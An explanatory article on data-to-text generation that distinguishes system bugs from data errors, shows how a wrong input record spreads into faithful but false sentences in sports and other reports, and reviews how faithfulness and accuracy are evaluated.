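# System bugs and data errors in generated text: how wrong input records produce faithful but false output

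## What is the difference between a system bug and a data error?

Data-to-text generation is the automatic production of written text from structured data, such as tables or database records. It is a branch of natural language generation, the study of computer systems that write. Newsrooms have long used it for articles that follow a fixed pattern. *Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg and Lin, 2025), a short overview of the field, lists weather, sports matches, earthquakes and elections as typical subjects. A textbook with the same title (Reiter, 2025) describes a system that the company Arria built in 2014 for the Met Office, Britain's weather service. The system turned tables of predicted temperature, wind and rain into written forecasts and was meant to cover 5,000 places, far more than human forecasters could easily write up.

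When a generated text is false, the cause may lie in the program or in the data. A system bug is a fault in the generator's rules, code or trained model that makes the text depart from the data. A data error is a false value in the data that shows up in the text, though the program may have worked correctly.

The input record is the data that the generator receives and should express. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, introduce the task with a record of two statements, each written as a subject, a property and a value: (Mozart, birthplace, Vienna) and (Mozart, birth year, 1756). The matching sentence is "Mozart was born in 1756 in Vienna." It works as an illustration of the task because it expresses both statements, adds nothing and reads naturally. But it is false, because Mozart was born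 in Salzburg. The generator did exactly what it should, so improving it would not correct the error.

A text is faithful if the input record supports it and accurate if it is true in the world, and it can be either one without the other. The Mozart sentence is faithful but false, which indicates a data error. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) makes much the same distinction, using "faithfulness" for consistency with the source and "factuality" for agreement with world knowledge. It also notes that some researchers treat the source itself as the fact, in which case the two words mean the same thing.

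Whether a mistake counts as a system bug or a data error can decide whether a piece of work passes or fails. In *Bad Data Means Bad Output*, Reiter (2019) recalls asking students to generate short biographies of actors from a data set that turned out to have gaps. For example, it omitted Sean Connery's Academy Award. When a student asked how anyone could write a good biography from such data, Reiter answered that marks would depend on faithfulness to the data set, not to reality. He adds that outside a university course, a reader with an inaccurate text does not care whether poor data or buggy programming caused it.

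### Why the text alone cannot show the cause

van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021), in *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, drew the distinction between the two causes while arguing that researchers should report their systems' mistakes more fully. A system problem, in their terms, is a malfunction of one or more components, or of the system as a whole. A data problem is an inaccuracy in the input that the output reflects. Suppose a player scores three goals in a match and the data record only one. Even a perfect system will then write a false report.

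Both halves of their definition matter, because a wrong value in a column that the generator never uses is a flaw in the record but produces no error in the text.

They distinguish both causes from text errors, which are countable mistakes in the finished text. They want to compare systems that work in very different ways, so the categories of error should not depend on how a system works. Readers also can't always infer the cause of an error from the text. If a match report credits the player with one goal, the record may have contained a one, or it may have contained a three and the program read the wrong column. The sentence would be the same in both cases, so a reader would have to check the record to find the cause.

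The same false sentence can sometimes be corrected in more than one way. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, asked people who knew basketball to mark errors in game summaries written by neural networks. They discuss the sentence "Lou Williams scored 30 points and had six rebounds." If those figures belong to another player, Solomon Hill, and Williams had 14 points and one rebound, then either the name is wrong or both numbers are. One annotator corrected a messier sentence from their collection to be about Goran Dragić, while another corrected it to be about Williams, who played for the opposing team. The annotators had instructions to prefer the reading with the fewest errors, which is a sensible rule for counting but gives no evidence about what went wrong inside the generator.

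For the same reason van Miltenburg and colleagues are wary of the word "hallucination". It sounds like a description of a text, but it already contains a diagnosis, because it places the cause in the generator. They observe that people use it almost exclusively of end-to-end systems, meaning single trained models that go straight from data to text, and hardly ever of systems built from separate hand-designed stages. Someone who calls a false sentence a hallucination has therefore probably made a guess about the machinery as well. (They mention a further objection, that the term is an unnecessary anthropomorphism that trivialises mental illness.)

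The word "hallucination" is too common to avoid, so it needs a narrow definition. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a stretch of text that the input does not support. Anyone who has both the text and the record can check for that without inspecting the generator. By this definition, text whose only fault is a data error contains no hallucination, because the faulty record supports it.

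Much recent writing uses "hallucination" more loosely. According to Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, researchers in machine translation first applied the term to translations unrelated to the source sentence. As language models grew more capable, it spread to any fluent statement that is factually wrong. In the paper's example, a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation might call the answer a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one in open question answering might not, because it is true.

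Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluation should state which "reference world" it treats as true and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. This helps with data errors because the verdict on them depends on that choice. If a record wrongly gives Mozart's birthplace as Vienna and the generator copies it accurately, "Mozart was born in Vienna" is correct when the record is the reference and a hallucination when the actual world is. Stating the reference makes the verdict clear, but it doesn't show whether the system or the data caused an error.

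### Four kinds of sentence

A sentence can be only faithful to its input record, only accurate, both, or neither. A system could write all four kinds of sentence from the Mozart record, which has the right year but the wrong birthplace.

| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **The record supports it** | Faithful and true: "Mozart was born in 1756." | Faithful but false: "Mozart was born in Vienna." |
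| **The record does not support it** | Unfaithful but true by luck: "Mozart was born in Salzburg." | Unfaithful and false: "Mozart was born in Prague." |

Data errors belong in the top right cell. System bugs that add or change content belong in the bottom row, even when the resulting sentence happens to be true. The Prague sentence is hard to classify because the record is wrong and the generator also departed from it, but only the generator's error is visible in the text.

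Generated text can include details that the input doesn't support, and those details may be true or false. Reiter gave ChatGPT a small table of weather figures without units and asked for a forecast. ChatGPT gave temperatures in degrees Celsius, which was right, and wind speeds in kilometres per hour, which was wrong because the figures were in miles per hour. Both units were errors when judged against the input, because the table supported neither, even though Celsius was correct.

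The record in that case did not contain the information, but a generator can also produce a true statement by contradicting a false record, as the Salzburg sentence does. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark for summaries, gives the example of a passage that states that water has a smell. The statement "water is odorless" then counts as a hallucination, although it is common knowledge.

Maynez and colleagues studied how often unfaithful statements turn out to be true. Trained annotators examined summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by neural systems and some by journalists. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the article, from extrinsic ones, which bring in material from outside it. More than 90% of the extrinsic ones were erroneous, though this figure comes from 2020 models and should not be applied to current ones. The models pretrained on large amounts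 of general text had the highest share of true additions, which suggests that these additions came partly from stored knowledge rather than luck alone. One system wrote that a London mayoral election took place in 2016, a correct date that the article did not mention, and in the same sentence invented a politician, "Zac Goldwin".

The word "supports" in the table also needs care. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, treats it as a question of whether the text follows logically from the record and whether the record follows logically from the text.

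- "An Italian restaurant" follows from the record but leaves out the price, so the text is too weak.
- "An affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant" adds a fact, so the text is too strong.
- "A vegetarian restaurant" neither follows from the record nor contradicts it, and the record does not follow from it either.
- "An affordable Norwegian restaurant" contradicts the record.

The first text is still faithful in the sense used here, because it leaves information out but does not make any up. van Deemter notes that this scheme does not depend on whether the output is true in the real world. Even if the restaurant were in fact Norwegian, the last text would still count as the worst match. Classifying mismatches between text and record more finely therefore does not help anyone detect a data error.

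A more recent formalisation does bring in the world, though it still leans on the reference. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, study tests in which a program compares a language model's answer with a short reference answer. They write two rules for labelling an answer *a* against a reference *R*, where 1 means "hallucinated":

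- Faithfulness label = 1 if *a* contains at least one claim that *R* does not support.
- Factual-correctness label = 1 if *a* contains at least one claim that *R* contradicts, or at least one specific claim that is untrue.

Their concern is the correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference, which the first rule counts as a hallucination and the second does not. If the false Mozart record replaces *R*, "Born in Vienna" gets 0 from the first rule and 1 from the second, which is exactly the pattern of a data error. "Born in Salzburg" gets 1 from both, although it is true, because even the second, factual rule counts a contradiction of the reference as a hallucination. That rule therefore works as intended only when the reference is right. Their annotators compared each answer with the reference first and could look elsewhere only when that did not settle a claim, so a wrong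 reference could easily have gone unnoticed.

### Rules, code and trained models

The distinction between system bugs and data errors fits hand-written generators best. Thomson and colleagues remark in a footnote that factual errors in rule-based systems "are simply code bugs or source data errors." In the simplest design, a programmer writes a sentence with gaps, and the program fills each gap with a value from the record. If the wrong value appears, either the record contained it or the program fetched it from the wrong place.

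van Miltenburg and Lin go further and write that rule-based and template-based approaches do not suffer from hallucination. That seems too strong if the word means unsupported content. Warczyński and colleagues had a language model write thousands of short rules in the programming language Python, which then generated text with no language model involved. In a manual check of 75 outputs, 13% contained facts that the data did not support. The figure was 33% for a neural model trained on the same data, and 7% for the language model when it wrote the texts directly. Wrong rules can evidently invent things too.

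In a rule-based system, a bug can be traced to a line of code and fixed. The researchers picked five of the faulty outputs at random and gave them to an experienced programmer, who worked without AI assistance. In each case, there was a line of code to find and change. The repairs took three minutes each on average, corrected all five outputs, and did not lower the automatic quality scores. Five cases are few, and the typical rule was only five lines long, so a large commercial system would surely take more work.

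Even for rule-based systems, the footnote's distinction is slightly too simple. Thomson and colleagues discuss basketball data that mark a game as "home" or "away" without naming the city. A home game for the Memphis Grizzlies is almost always in Memphis, but the league sometimes stages games abroad. A rule that fills in "Memphis" for every home game would eventually produce a false sentence, even though the record was true and the code ran as its programmer intended. This error counts as a system bug because the generator added something that the record did not contain, but the cause is a bad assumption rather than a coding mistake. The researchers do not want to ban such inferences, which they consider much of the value of a written summary. This is one of their reasons for judging texts against the real world instead of the input data.

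Faults are much harder to find in trained models. A generator finds patterns in the data, chooses what to mention, orders it and puts it into words. A programmer can inspect these steps one by one in a rule-based system, but in an end-to-end model the same decisions are, as Reiter puts it, "buried in a neural network". Van Miltenburg and colleagues accept that system problems are harder to identify in such models, and look to research on explaining models for help.

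A second difficulty is that a trained model's output depends on two kinds of data, the input record and the examples the model learned from. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser, 2019) measured how faults in the examples can affect the output. The study used a well-known collection of restaurant records with descriptions written by paid online workers. By an earlier estimate, up to 40% of the descriptions omitted or added information. For instance, one record placed a coffee shop by the riverside, but the worker's description put it in the city centre.

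The researchers kept the human texts and used a script to correct the records to match them. Then they retrained the generators and compared them on the original test records. They measured the slot error rate, which is the number of added, missing and wrong facts divided by the number of facts in the records. The rate fell from 4.27% to 0.12% for a neural generator called TGen. Most of the errors were omissions. For a second neural generator, the rate fell only from 31.51% to 29.37%.

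For diagnosis, an error that comes from bad training examples is a system bug, although in everyday speech it would be called a data error. TGen's texts departed from the test records it was given, so editing those records would have been pointless. The fault was in the generator, which had learned from the bad examples, and the remedy was to clean them and train it again. The term "bad data" can thus refer to a false input record, which is a data error, or to a flawed training set, which leads to a system bug.

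Training only on truthful text would not remove the problem either. In *“Lying” in computer-generated texts*, van Deemter and Reiter give the example of a model that has often seen "coughing" followed by "and sneezing", and so describes a patient who only coughs as "coughing and sneezing". Gaps in the record can lead to the same behaviour. In his 2019 piece, Reiter mentions generators that called a coffee shop cheap when the record gave no price. Most coffee shops are cheap, so this would be a reasonable guess for a program that recommends places to eat, but in a description it is an invention. It is hard to say whether the data or the system is at fault, because either a fuller record or a more cautious model would probably have prevented the error.

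The distinction is hardest to apply when a language model answers from memory, because there is no input record to compare with the answer. Several websites once wrongly described Reiter as an Israeli computer scientist. He eventually got them to correct the error, but in 2023 ChatGPT still repeated the claim, presumably because it had learned from old versions of the pages. This looks very like a data error, but there is no identifiable record that the model was supposed to express.

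Counting everything the model has read as its input would not save the definition under classical logic. Van Deemter points out in a footnote that such an input would tend to contradict itself, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Every sentence would then count as faithful, and the term would be useless unless one switched to a logic that tolerates inconsistency. The problem largely goes away when a language model answers from a supplied document. The document then serves as the input record, so one can check whether the answer matches it and, separately, whether the document is true.

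## How does one wrong record become several false sentences?

A generator copies values from a record, but it also adds them up, compares them and chooses words to suit the result, so one mistake in the data can make many sentences false. Van Miltenburg and colleagues give the example of a player who scores three goals when the data contain only one, which illustrates this well if we extend it to a whole match report.

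### A 3-2 win that becomes a 2-1 defeat

Suppose team A beats team B 3-2 at home, and A's striker scores all three of A's goals. The person logging the match misses the striker's second and third goals. The record is just a list of goals, and the generator works out the score from it.

| Minute | Scorer | Real score (A-B) | Score according to the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | A's striker | 1-0 | 1-0 |
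| 30 | Team B | 1-1 | 1-1 |
| 55 | A's striker | 2-1 | goal missing |
| 70 | Team B | 2-2 | 1-2 |
| 88 | A's striker | 3-2 | goal missing |

Suppose also that A had won its previous four matches, and that the league awards three points for a win and none for a defeat. A generator with no bugs at all might write:

> Team B came from behind to beat team A 2-1. A's striker opened the scoring in the 12th minute with the home side's only goal, but B equalised in the 30th and scored the winner in the 70th. The defeat ends A's run of four straight wins and leaves the team with no points from the match.

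All of this follows from the data, but most of it is false. B did not win, the score was not 2-1, the striker's first goal was not A's only one, and B's "winner" made it 2-2. A earned three points and continued its winning run. Only the opening goal and the 30th-minute equaliser are right. The text omits the striker's hat-trick (three goals by one player in a match), which would surely have been the headline.

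Which goals are missing also matters. If the list contained only the striker's 88th-minute goal, B would seem to have been 2-0 up by then, and the winning goal would look like a late consolation.

Real generators make this kind of calculation. *PASS* (van der Lee, Krahmer and Wubben, 2017) describes a program that writes Dutch football reports from data on the website Goal.com. It stores sentences with gaps in them, grouped by situation, such as equalisers, deciding goals and goals by a player who has already scored. The program checks which groups' conditions are met, then picks a sentence at random from those groups. With the faulty list above, B's second goal would fail the test for an equaliser and pass the test for a deciding goal.

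The random choice favours sentences with more conditions attached, because human reporters tend to prefer specific language. This makes reports livelier, but when the data are wrong, it also makes a specific false sentence, such as one about B's "winner", more likely than a harmless one saying that B scored.

### How the error travels

An error spreads most directly when the generator copies it. If the record wrongly lists one goal for the striker, the text gives the striker one goal. Thomson and Reiter (2021), in *Generation Challenges*, distinguish numbers that a generator copies from numbers that it calculates, such as a half-time score added up from the quarter scores. They were classifying the mistakes of neural generators, but a data error can also reach the text through either copying or calculation.

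Addition passes the error on in full. The match appears to have had three goals instead of five. If the striker had nine goals from nine earlier matches, his season total becomes 10 instead of 12. Averaging reduces the error, giving 1.0 goals a match instead of 1.2. Over 50 matches, the two missing goals would change the average by only 0.04, which could disappear when the program rounds the figure. The error grows in the league table, where A has three points too few and B three too many, so two missing goals make the gap between the clubs wrong by six points.

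Comparisons are less predictable, because they depend only on which value is larger. Missing two goals turned a win into a defeat, but if the logger had missed only one, the match would have become a 2-2 draw. A comparison can also be false because of an error in the record of someone the sentence never names. Thomson and Reiter discuss a claim about a basketball team, the Nets, that "the only other Net to reach double figures in points was Ben McLemore". A program has to check every player on the team to write this correctly, so a wrong value for any of them could make the claim false.

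A small error can change how a performance is described if it crosses a threshold. In basketball, a double-double means that a player reached ten or more in exactly two of five categories: points, rebounds, assists, steals and blocks. Suppose a player has 20 points, 9 rebounds and single figures in everything else. Thomson and colleagues point out that giving the 9 rebounds as 10 could be a more serious error than giving them as 8, even though both are wrong by one. The extra rebound creates a false double-double. If the player also had ten assists, it would turn a real double-double into a false triple-double. Reporters like phrases such as "his fourth consecutive double-double", so the error can carry over into reports of later games.

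Real games are often this close. In one that Thomson and colleagues reproduce, Andre Drummond of the Detroit Pistons had 12 points and exactly 10 rebounds, and the human reporter mentioned his double-double. One fewer rebound in the data would have removed the double-double. The same report praised all five Orlando starters for reaching double figures in points. One of them had 11, so if the data had given that player two fewer points, it would no longer have supported the claim about all five. Doubling Drummond's rebounds to 20 would have left "double-double" correct. An error affects these descriptions only when the real and recorded values fall on opposite sides of the threshold, however far apart they are.

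Choosing a descriptive word often involves a threshold too, though a vaguer one. Thomson and Reiter separate words with clear definitions, such as "out-scored", from fuzzy ones such as "strong". A programmer might have the system call a one-goal win "narrow" and a three-goal win "dominant". If the data then records a 3-0 win as 1-0, the text will call it narrow instead of dominant. This error is harder to catch than a wrong score because nobody can look up "dominant" in a table. Even the trained annotators sometimes disagreed about whether a player or team had "led".

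In PASS, the result also determines the tone. The program has separate sets of sentences for wins, draws and defeats, and writes two versions of each report, one for each club's supporters. In a sample pair, the winners' fans read about a "well deserved equalizer" and the losers' fans about "two lucky goals". With the faulty list, A's supporters would get a disappointed account of a match their team won.

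Finally, a data error can cause a report to omit a true fact. When the hat-trick is missing, readers see no false sentence to object to. Van Deemter and Reiter argue that some omissions are inevitable, because a text short enough to read cannot include everything relevant. Readers are used to this, so they have little reason to suspect that a fact missing from the text is also missing from the data. PASS's developers deliberately dropped roughly half of the sentence types they found in human reports, partly because Goal.com had no data for them.

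A missing record can also lead to an explicit false statement. Database researchers use the term "closed-world assumption" for the rule that anything not in the database did not happen. PASS needs something like this rule because it has sentences for matches without a yellow card. If the logger misses the only booking, the program can report that there were none. "The home side's only goal" in the invented report is false for the same reason.

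### Why some sentences stay true

The conclusion of a valid argument must be true if its premises are true, but it can be true or false if a premise is false. A won 3-2, but the record gives the score as 1-2. It follows from the wrong score that B won, which is false. It also follows that both teams scored and that the margin was one goal, which are both true. The generator calculated the margin from the wrong score, but the result is correct because the margin is one goal in both 3-2 and 1-2.

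Let *w* be the real values, *r* the values in the record and *f* the calculation behind a sentence. The sentence is true whenever *f(r) = f(w)*, even if *r* and *w* differ. Copying a number repeats any error in it. Working out who won reduces many different scores to one of three answers, so a wrong score often still gives the right answer.

A true sentence is therefore weak evidence that the record is right. If the 3-0 win is recorded as 1-0, the generator would still correctly write that A won, earned three points, extended its run and did not concede. An editor who checked only who won would find nothing wrong. But A's goal difference would be two too low, which could matter months later if A finished level on points with another club and the league used goal difference to separate them. Errors like this probably last longer than obvious ones because nobody has a reason to correct them.

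Two mistakes can also cancel out in the team's total. If the logger had credited the striker's second and third goals to a teammate, the score, the winner and the points would still have been right, and only the sentences about the two players would have been wrong.

### When the record contradicts itself

Storing the same information twice can expose an error. Suppose the match data also include a final score of 3-2, entered by someone else. The list contains three goals but the score implies five, so a program could detect the conflict before writing anything.

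The data that van der Lee and colleagues collected for PASS list the final score separately from the goals. PASS gives the score in the opening of its report and describes the goals in the body. A faulty list of goals would therefore probably lead to a report that gave the score as 3-2 but described only three goals. An attentive reader could see that something was wrong. If the program had calculated the score from the list, the sentences would all have agreed with one another.

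Deriving every statement from one field keeps a report from contradicting itself, which can happen when separate copies of a fact no longer match. But when that field is wrong, readers won't see a contradiction that could alert them to the error.

Basketball statistics contain more of this overlap. A player's points should equal twice the field goals (shots scored in open play), plus one for each field goal from three-point range, plus the free throws. In the Orlando game, Tobias Harris made ten field goals, three of them from three-point range, and one free throw. That gives 20 + 3 + 1 = 24, the number in the points column. If someone had typed 34, the sum would not have matched. Rebounds have no such formula, but the data include team totals, so a false tenth rebound would make the players' rebounds add up to one more than the team's total.

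A conflict between two fields shows that at least one is wrong but not which one, and finding out usually takes an external reference. The second field can't reveal an error in the first if a program computed it from the first, or if both came from the same mistaken person. For example, if a stadium announcer got the score wrong and two people wrote it down, their records would agree.

### One record, many texts

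Most records feed more than one text. The *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) notes that a computer can easily write separate match reports for each team's fans, which a human journalist would not do, if only for lack of time. It also describes a system for neonatal care that turns the same data into different texts for doctors, nurses and parents. If a measurement in the baby's record were wrong, all three texts could repeat the error in different words. A parent who compared notes with a nurse might feel reassured that the two accounts agreed, although both came from the same wrong number.

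How far an error spreads depends on what the value describes. Suppose a service writes 5,000 match reports a week from a shared table. If one club's stadium is wrong, the error reaches only the reports of that club's home matches. If the number of points for a win is wrong, the error could affect every report that mentions league standings. A data error affects every text that uses the false value, even when different programs write those texts. Bugs can also repeat on this scale, but they affect the texts that use the faulty rule, even when the data are correct.

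An error can also reappear in later reports. *Xiaomingbot* (2020) describes a multilingual news robot whose football articles include a pre-match section based on each team's past results. A program like this would mention A's supposed defeat again before A's next match. If A won that match, the following report might describe the win as a recovery from defeat, when it was really A's sixth win in a row. Correcting the list would fix future reports, but someone would still have to find and replace the old ones.

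### When a published text becomes the next source

Replacing the old reports matters all the more because another program may use them as input. A generator that took the report of B's win as its source could summarise it accurately and still produce a false summary. The error would also be harder to find, since the faulty list of goals would be one step further from the new text.

Reusing generated text can also turn a system bug into a data error, if one generator invents a detail and a second one copies it accurately. Human writing can introduce errors in the same way. Thomson and colleagues found 63 mistakes in 40 basketball summaries written by people, including a playing time of 34 minutes written as 43. A program that took its statistics from these summaries would inherit the mistakes.

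In one documented case, a language model's output became a source for more generated text. On 27 October 2025, Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an AI-written alternative to Wikipedia. Within days, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected 883,858 of its articles, almost the whole site. They found 1,050 citations to publicly shared conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI. That is only about one citation for every 840 articles.

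Triedman and Mantzarlis's main example is the encyclopedia article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former prime minister of Belgium. One sentence describes how the aftermath of a 1999 dioxin contamination scandal affected public trust in Belgian institutions. Its source is a conversation that began when a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt. Grok ended its answer by calling the dirt "some solid, some speculative", but the encyclopedia sentence omits this warning. Triedman and Mantzarlis suggest the name "LLM auto-citogenesis" for this loop, in which a language model's text appears on another site and the same model, or a closely related one, then uses it to write an encyclopedia.

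They do not show that the sentence about Verhofstadt is false, so the case is evidence of how an error could spread, not of a particular error. They did find a grammatical error that appeared in both places. Wikipedia's article on an Indian power station contained the phrase "Commissioned on 1996", and Grokipedia's article had exactly the same words, without crediting Wikipedia. Across the site, only about one citation in 100,000 pointed to Wikipedia or its sister projects, even though more than half of the articles carried a notice saying that they were adapted from it. Someone trying to trace an error to its origin would often have had no link to follow. The amount of text available for reuse also grew quickly. According to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), Grokipedia had more than six million articles by mid-January 2026, and analyses had found factual errors in its entries.

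Before a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, West Midlands Police wrote a report for the group that advises on safety at public events in Birmingham. The report, dated 24 October 2025, stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham in November 2023, but there was no such match. Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, reports that one interviewee attributed the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable had told the inspectors that the force did not use AI to prepare the report.

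The match may have been a "hallucination", but Copilot was being used as a search tool, so it could also have accurately repeated a false web page. Either way, the match was now in an official document. The group had already advised against giving tickets to Maccabi's fans, and its chair intended to rely on the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue".

The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a parliamentary report, found that some of the force's key claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. Senior officers later repeated the inaccurate information in meetings with the safety group and in evidence to MPs. People passed the text on in this case, but a second program that summarised the police report faithfully would also have had to treat the West Ham match as real.

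## Can evaluation scores tell the two apart?

Researchers score generated texts either for faithfulness to the input record, also called fidelity, or for truth in the world. Neither score can separate data errors from system bugs by itself. A fidelity score misses data errors because the text matches the record, and a truth score counts false statements from both causes without distinguishing them.

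### Fidelity to the data or truth in the world

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, describe a way to find mistakes in computer-written basketball stories. They count a statement as a mistake if it is untrue. In one of their examples, a system with no information about upcoming games wrote that the Phoenix Suns would next play away against the Boston Celtics. They call this pure hallucination, but under their rules it would not be an error if the Suns did play in Boston next.

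Their main reason is that truth is closer to what users want. Checking for truth also allows sensible inferences, such as placing a home game in the team's home city. The other reasons are practical. Annotators who know basketball can look things up on websites they already use, and needn't check whether each true statement also appears in the data. Different systems may work from different data, so checking fidelity would mean showing annotators each system's input separately. Thomson and colleagues later added that some systems may draw on databases, written reports and the internet, which makes it almost impossible to specify the input.

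These are mostly arguments for accepting texts that go beyond the record and turn out to be right. None of them is about wrong records, and counting data errors against a system too is a side effect of the choice.

Thomson and Reiter acknowledge that others see the matter differently. The opposing view is that a generator should answer only for the data it receives. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, adopt it for a benchmark in which language models respond to requests about a supplied document. A model must rely on the document alone, even where its own knowledge conflicts with it. They argue that this measures something separate from what models learn in pretraining, and that handling new requests about a familiar document is an important use in its own right. (They call a response "accurate" if the document supports it, so readers who know the word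 from Thomson and Reiter could easily misread the results.)

Sometimes an evaluator can only check whether a text is faithful to its input. If a company asks for a summary of its unpublished accounts, an outside evaluator has only those accounts to check the summary against.

False records can even be useful for training. Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent (2026), in *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, trained small models on texts that larger models had written from structured data. For some training sets they altered a fifth of the records, for example by changing the birth rate for a given year. The texts written from those records were presumably false, but the small models could still learn from them how to put a record into words. When one of the two larger models wrote the texts, errors per chart caption fell from 1.52 with an unaltered training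 set to 0.45 with an altered set of the same size. When the other wrote them, errors rose slightly, from 1.34 to 1.49.

### Counting the errors by hand

Thomson and Reiter's protocol has four steps.

1. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, mark the errors in a story that the researchers have already checked. Only those who find at least 70% of the known errors can continue. Of the 18 who tried, ten made no effort, four failed, and one passed but took no further work, which left three.
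2. Each of the three reads every story and highlights the words that are untrue, checking them against public statistics. In the later study, Thomson and colleagues supplied links to the website Basketball Reference.
3. The annotators put each error in a category and add a correction where they can.
4. The researchers merge the three sets of annotations and keep the majority opinion.

The error categories are wrong numbers, wrong names (including days of the week), other wrong words, context errors, statements that can't be checked, and a small number of other errors. A context error is literally true but misleading. In one example, a passage about the Memphis Grizzlies includes the statement that Isaiah Thomas "added 15 points", which wrongly suggests that he played for them rather than their opponents. Checking a 300-word story cost about $30 and took half an hour of a researcher's time.

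In 21 stories by three neural systems, the annotators found 418 errors, about 20 per story. They found 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names, 80 wrong words, 19 context errors, 6 uncheckable statements and 3 other errors, and reached no majority on how to categorize the remaining 21. Thomson and Reiter thought publishable sports stories would need fewer than one error per story, preferably 0.1. Thomson and colleagues then applied the protocol to 90 texts, 30 from each of the same three systems, and found averages of 24.3, 18.8 and 16.8 errors per text.

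Those systems date from 2017 to 2020 and are now outdated. Song and colleagues report 0.37 errors per ice hockey summary for GPT-4.1, and 0.02 for an open model with 32 billion parameters that they had trained further on data-to-text examples. They checked the summaries against the input data, not against what happened in the games. A rate of 0.02 therefore means that the model almost never departed from its records, but it doesn't measure how many summaries were false because a record was wrong.

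The older systems had also looked much better on an automatic score called relation generation, which uses a trained model to extract facts from the text, such as a player's points, and checks them against the record. Precision is the share of extracted facts that match. Two of the three systems had precision above 0.87 but averaged 18.8 and 16.8 errors per text.

Thomson and Reiter tested this score against their annotators and found that it caught only 34% of the wrong numbers and 39% of the wrong names. It could not detect other kinds of error. It also failed when the text and the data presented a fact in different forms. One story wrongly had the Toronto Raptors leading 64-52 at half-time, but the score missed the error because the data gave points only by quarter.

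Relation generation measures fidelity to the input record, so it counts a wrong value as correct if the generator copied it from the record. Some of the gap between the high precision and the long lists of errors could come from such data errors. Probably not much of it does, because the score is known to miss many errors, but the two numbers alone aren't enough to tell.

The protocol's categories don't separate data errors from bugs either. A wrong rebound count counts as a number error whether the record was wrong or the generator misread it. The researchers designed the categories to be useful to developers and easy for annotators to understand. Their final list gives each error's position, category and correction, but not the value in the record.

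Thomson and colleagues had four people re-examine every entry on which the original annotators had not fully agreed, and concluded that about 98% of the whole list were real errors. Anyone with the original data could still add a column with the record's value, which would be enough to sort most of the number and name errors by cause. A data error could still go unnoticed if the record and the public website had copied it from the same source.

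### Scores that rely on human-written texts

Many automatic scores compare the output with a reference, a text that a person wrote about the same data. BLEU, the best known, measures how many short word sequences the two texts share. The reference is a third standard, separate from both the input record and the real-world facts.

References contain errors too. Thomson and colleagues found 63 mistakes in 40 human-written summaries, about 1.6 per text, although they had expected very few. This count excludes 355 errors that they planted to keep the annotators alert, 94% of which the annotators found. It also excludes statements that nobody could check, which averaged 3.25 per text, probably because human reporters know things that aren't in the statistics. Some of the 63 mistakes came from copying a neighbouring row or column, while others were matters of judgement, such as whether a player's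 teammates had really been "ice cold".

One of these reference summaries gives a player 43 minutes when the true figure is 34. Scoring against it would penalize a generator for correctly writing 34 and reward one for writing 43. If the reference is right and the record is wrong, a generator loses credit for copying its record correctly. A low score could therefore come from a bug, a data error or a mistake in the reference.

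One wrong digit barely changes the score of a long text. Two correct reports of the same game can also choose different facts and share few words. Thomson and colleagues say they have seen no evidence that BLEU or similar scores predict factual accuracy, and advise against using them for that purpose.

### What logic can establish

Van Deemter's logical classification of mismatches lets us work out exactly where the two standards differ. Here *R* is the record, *T* is the text, and *R* ⊨ *T* means that *T* follows from *R*.

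One of his examples is a weather record that puts the temperature above 22°C. The last two columns below show whether each text is true, which his scheme leaves out, "for better or worse" as he puts it. The record is true if the actual temperature is 22.5°C and false if it is 21.5°C.

| Text | Relation to the record | Real temperature 22.5°C | Real temperature 21.5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Above 22" | Well matched: each follows from the other | True | False |
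| "Above 21" | Too weak: *R* ⊨ *T* only | True | True |
| "Above 23" | Too strong: *T* ⊨ *R* only | False | False |
| "Below 25" | Independent: neither follows | True | True |
| "Below 22" | Contradictory: *R* rules out *T* | False | True |

When the record is false, a well-matched text, the best category in the scheme, must also be false because it is equivalent to the record. A text that is too strong must be false too, since its truth would make the record true. A text that is too weak may be true or false ("above 21" would be false at 20°C). A text that contradicts its record, the worst category, may be true, but only if the record is wrong.

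Van Deemter points out that logical consequence is also hard to apply to vague language. For instance, it is unclear whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22°C.

A pilot study that van Deemter describes shows how easily the two standards get mixed up. Experts were applying his categories to advertisements, some of which praised a place's "amazing atmosphere" without any support in the data. The researchers encouraged them to let this pass because nobody could easily prove it false in court. Van Deemter notes that this meant judging whether the text was likely to be true instead of whether it followed from the input.

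### Scores that see only the record and the text

Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, used logical consequence to score generated text automatically. They used a neural network trained to classify whether one passage follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A simple template first turns each fact in the record into a sentence. The network then checks whether each fact follows from the generated text, to detect omissions, and whether the text follows from all the facts together, to detect hallucinations.

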